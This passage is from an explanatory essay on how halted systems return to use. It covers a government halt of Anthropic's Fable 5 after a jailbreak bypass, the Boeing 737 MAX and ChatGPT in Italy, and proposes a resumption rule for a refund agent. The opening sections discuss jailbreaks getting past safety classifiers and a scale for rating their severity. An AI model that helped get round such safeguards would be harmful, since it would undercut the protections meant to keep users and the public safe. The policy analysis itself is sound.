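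Government scientists from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards. CAISI is independent of Anthropic but is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the halt. According to Anthropic, the scientists agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, the test doesn't explain why Fable 5 was too dangerous on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June. The 99% figure doesn't explain it either, because it measures resistance to one technique that everyone involved already knew about.

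Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass, because defenders need a model that repairs code. Anthropic was able to block the technique with the new classifier, but the extra false alarms in ordinary coding suggest she was right that a fix would interfere with legitimate work.

There was a sensible reason to bring Mythos 5 back first, although it had fewer safeguards. Its users were known institutions, so the government could limit the risk by choosing who had access. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter listed these institutions in an annex. Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account, so its safety depended on the classifiers.

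Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it leaves to the attacker and how easily others can find it. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools automatically rates 0. Based on Anthropic's account, the technique used in the June bypass would probably have rated 0.

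A published scale would have given both sides something definite to argue about, but this one measures a jailbreak against the tools available at the time, so a rating can fall while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. A jailbreak that helped find it in 2021, before it was known, would be serious, while one that found it today would rate 0. A halted model could therefore qualify to return because its competitors had caught up, which would make keeping it offline less protective without making the model any safer.

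### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators took much longer to clear the Boeing 737 MAX, and they set out what Boeing had to correct. Two crashes had killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. FlightGlobal (2020) reports that the FAA, which had grounded the aircraft in March 2019, rescinded its order on 18 November 2020.

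The investigation found problems beyond the fault that had caused the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25* lists six design issues and one maintenance issue that the FAA wanted corrected. Three of the design issues concerned only MCAS. The required changes included rerouting some of the wires that control the tail to meet the rules on keeping wires apart, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

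A separate board reviewed Boeing's corrections. Its experts came from NASA, the US Air Force, a government transport research centre and the FAA itself, and none had taken part in the original approval, according to FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The board delivered its final report the day before the FAA lifted the grounding order. Steve Dickson, the FAA's head and a trained pilot, took the new pilot training and then flew the aircraft for two hours (FAA, 2020) before signing the release.

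After the FAA cleared the Boeing 737 Max, it still had to approve each US airline's training programme and inspect every aircraft built since the grounding before airlines could carry passengers in it, IndustryWeek reports. Each grounded aircraft also needed a sensor test and a flight without passengers. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing 737 Max cleared by FAA to take to the skies again*, nearly 400 had been in service when the grounding began, and Boeing had built about 450 more since. American Airlines planned to begin with one daily round trip between New York and Miami. Regulators abroad decided separately, with Europe's clearing the aircraft in January 2021 and China's in December 2021.

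This process took 20 months. Flying reports that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the FAA's review and what they saw as its close ties with Boeing. The corrections covered only the faults that investigators had looked for. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a manufacturing fault unrelated to MCAS. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and, about three weeks later, began letting them return one by one after inspection.

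### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 lasted four weeks. On 30 March its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access there. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training models on it, and did not check users' ages. It was also concerned that ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and it cited a leak ten days earlier that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

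On 11 April the Garante published its conditions, with a separate deadline for each:

| Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Explain how it uses personal data, let people object to its use in training, let them correct or erase false information, and ask users to confirm their age |
| 15 May | Run a publicity campaign telling Italians about their rights |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for verifying ages |
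| 30 September | Have age verification working |

OpenAI wrote to the regulator, the Garante, describing its changes, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had not met every condition as written. It said that correcting false statements about people was technically impossible, and offered to erase the data instead. The Garante allowed the return anyway and continued its investigation.

In December 2024 Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and lacked proper age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. When the regulator let ChatGPT return in April 2023, it had therefore only allowed the service to run while it investigated whether ChatGPT had been lawful, with conditions still to meet by set dates.

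This suited the harm involved, because the regulator was worried about privacy and children's access, where a few more months of imperfect service did limited damage. By contrast, it would have been reckless to let the 737 MAX carry passengers while Boeing worked on a plan for its software.

### Proof, the clock and negotiation

The three returns differed mainly in what outsiders could check:

| | Boeing 737 MAX | ChatGPT in Italy | Fable 5 |
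|---|---|---|---|
| Time out of use | 20 months | 4 weeks | 19 days |
| Conditions public before the return | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who checked the changes | The FAA and a separate board | The regulator, relying largely on OpenAI's description | Anthropic and CAISI |
| Who authorised the return | The head of the FAA | The regulator | The Commerce Secretary |
| How use resumed | Aircraft by aircraft | All at once, with later deadlines | All at once, after chosen institutions had got Mythos 5 back |

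Regulators let the 737 MAX return to service once they had proof that Boeing had corrected specific faults. Such proof is worth waiting for when a mistake could kill hundreds of people, but it requires a definite fault. Nobody can prove that a language model has no jailbreaks, and Anthropic says perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer. A workable standard for a model would be a success rate on a test agreed beforehand, such as blocking 99% of attempts by testers who are free to invent their own techniques.

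A stock market can reopen after a set time, but waiting doesn't fix a faulty AI model. A deadline can still constrain the authority that ordered the halt. Rasser proposes a new agency that would review an urgent threat within 72 hours and could then order temporary restrictions. The agency would have to get the finding independently validated and publish a written decision within 30 days. If it missed its deadlines, the order would lapse.

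Sceptics doubt that anyone could examine a frontier model in 72 hours, when developers test their own for months. Rasser answers that the agency would only check one specific claim against tests it had already run before the model's release. A bigger risk is that the order lapses before the agency finishes. CAISI, which he suggests as the agency's technical core, has about 30 staff, and a dangerous model shouldn't return because they were too busy to check it in time. When the deadline passes, the order could instead go automatically to a judge, and the government would have to justify each further day of the halt.

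Fable 5 returned through negotiation in 19 days, although the two sides never publicly agreed on how serious the bypass was. Negotiation can also produce remedies that no rule provides for, such as restoring access for vetted institutions first. But the side under more pressure concedes more. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic had recently filed to go public and that the risk of another shutdown could have affected the sale of shares. Some of Anthropic's promises concerns models it had not yet built, which had no bearing on whether Fable 5 was safe. Outsiders could see that the parties had settled but had little means of judging whether the danger had passed.

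CNAS proposes a standing process that would leave less to bargaining. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate its severity. The government's response would depend on the rating and could range from requiring a patch to cutting off public access. Testing other companies' models at the start would have addressed Anthropic's main argument within days, whichever side the results favoured.

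### A resumption rule for the refund agent

The retailer can insist on proof because it can count wrong refunds. Ten clerks can check 300 cases in three hours, so each live trial uses 300. A sound agent makes a mistake about once in 2,000 cases. If the retailer allows one mistake per trial, a sound agent will fail about 1% of the time, compared with 14% if it allows none. But allowing one mistake also raises the chance that an agent that gets 1% of cases wrong will pass, from 5% to 20%. Requiring it to pass two trials in a row lowers that chance to 4%.

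The retailer will be under pressure to hurry. Suppose it halted the agent at 10:15 a.m. and the corrected version is ready for live trials at 2 p.m. By then, 4,500 customers are waiting. The queue grows by 5,100 during two three-hour trials, reaching about 9,600 when full service resumes at 8 p.m. The agent's normal speed of 20 cases a minute only keeps up with new arrivals. At 25 a minute, it would need 32 hours to clear the queue.

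If the cause was simple and certain, such as a misplaced decimal point, the retailer might reasonably skip the second trial and spare 1,800 people the wait. A hospital restarting an agent that approves prescriptions should run both trials and probably make them longer.

The person who signs off on the system's return should be the one responsible for wrong payments. At the retailer that is the finance manager, with a deputy on every shift. The head of customer service is responsible for the queue, so she can argue for bringing the system back sooner but can't authorise it.

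The whole rule fits on a page:

| Step | What the agent does | Pass | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Nothing | An engineer can reproduce the wrong refunds and explain them | The engineer who found the cause |
| Fix and replay, 30 minutes | Decides the 300 refunds from the fault and 300 older complaints again, with payments off | The fault never recurs, and each set has at most one other mistake | A second engineer, who worked on neither the update nor the fix |
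| Trial 1, 3 hours | Proposes 100 refunds an hour, which clerks approve before any money moves | At most 1 of 300 is wrong | The finance manager |
| Trial 2, 3 hours | Pays 10 refunds a minute, half its normal rate | At most 1 of 300 refunds chosen at random is wrong, and the circuit breaker doesn't trip | The finance manager |
| Full service | Pays 20 refunds a minute, or 25 while there is a queue | At most 2 of 700 refunds checked over the first week are wrong | The finance manager |

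1. The suspension never expires by itself. Every four hours, the finance manager records what is still missing and who is working on it.
2. An engineer restores the agent's password while the program is idle and has no payments waiting. The finance manager then gives a separate command to start.
3. The circuit breaker's limit changes with the agent's speed. It is 7 flags in ten minutes at half speed, 10 at normal speed and 11 at 25 refunds a minute.
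4. Any clerk on duty may halt the agent again at any step.
5. If the agent fails a step, the finance manager suspends payments and the engineers go back to looking for the cause.
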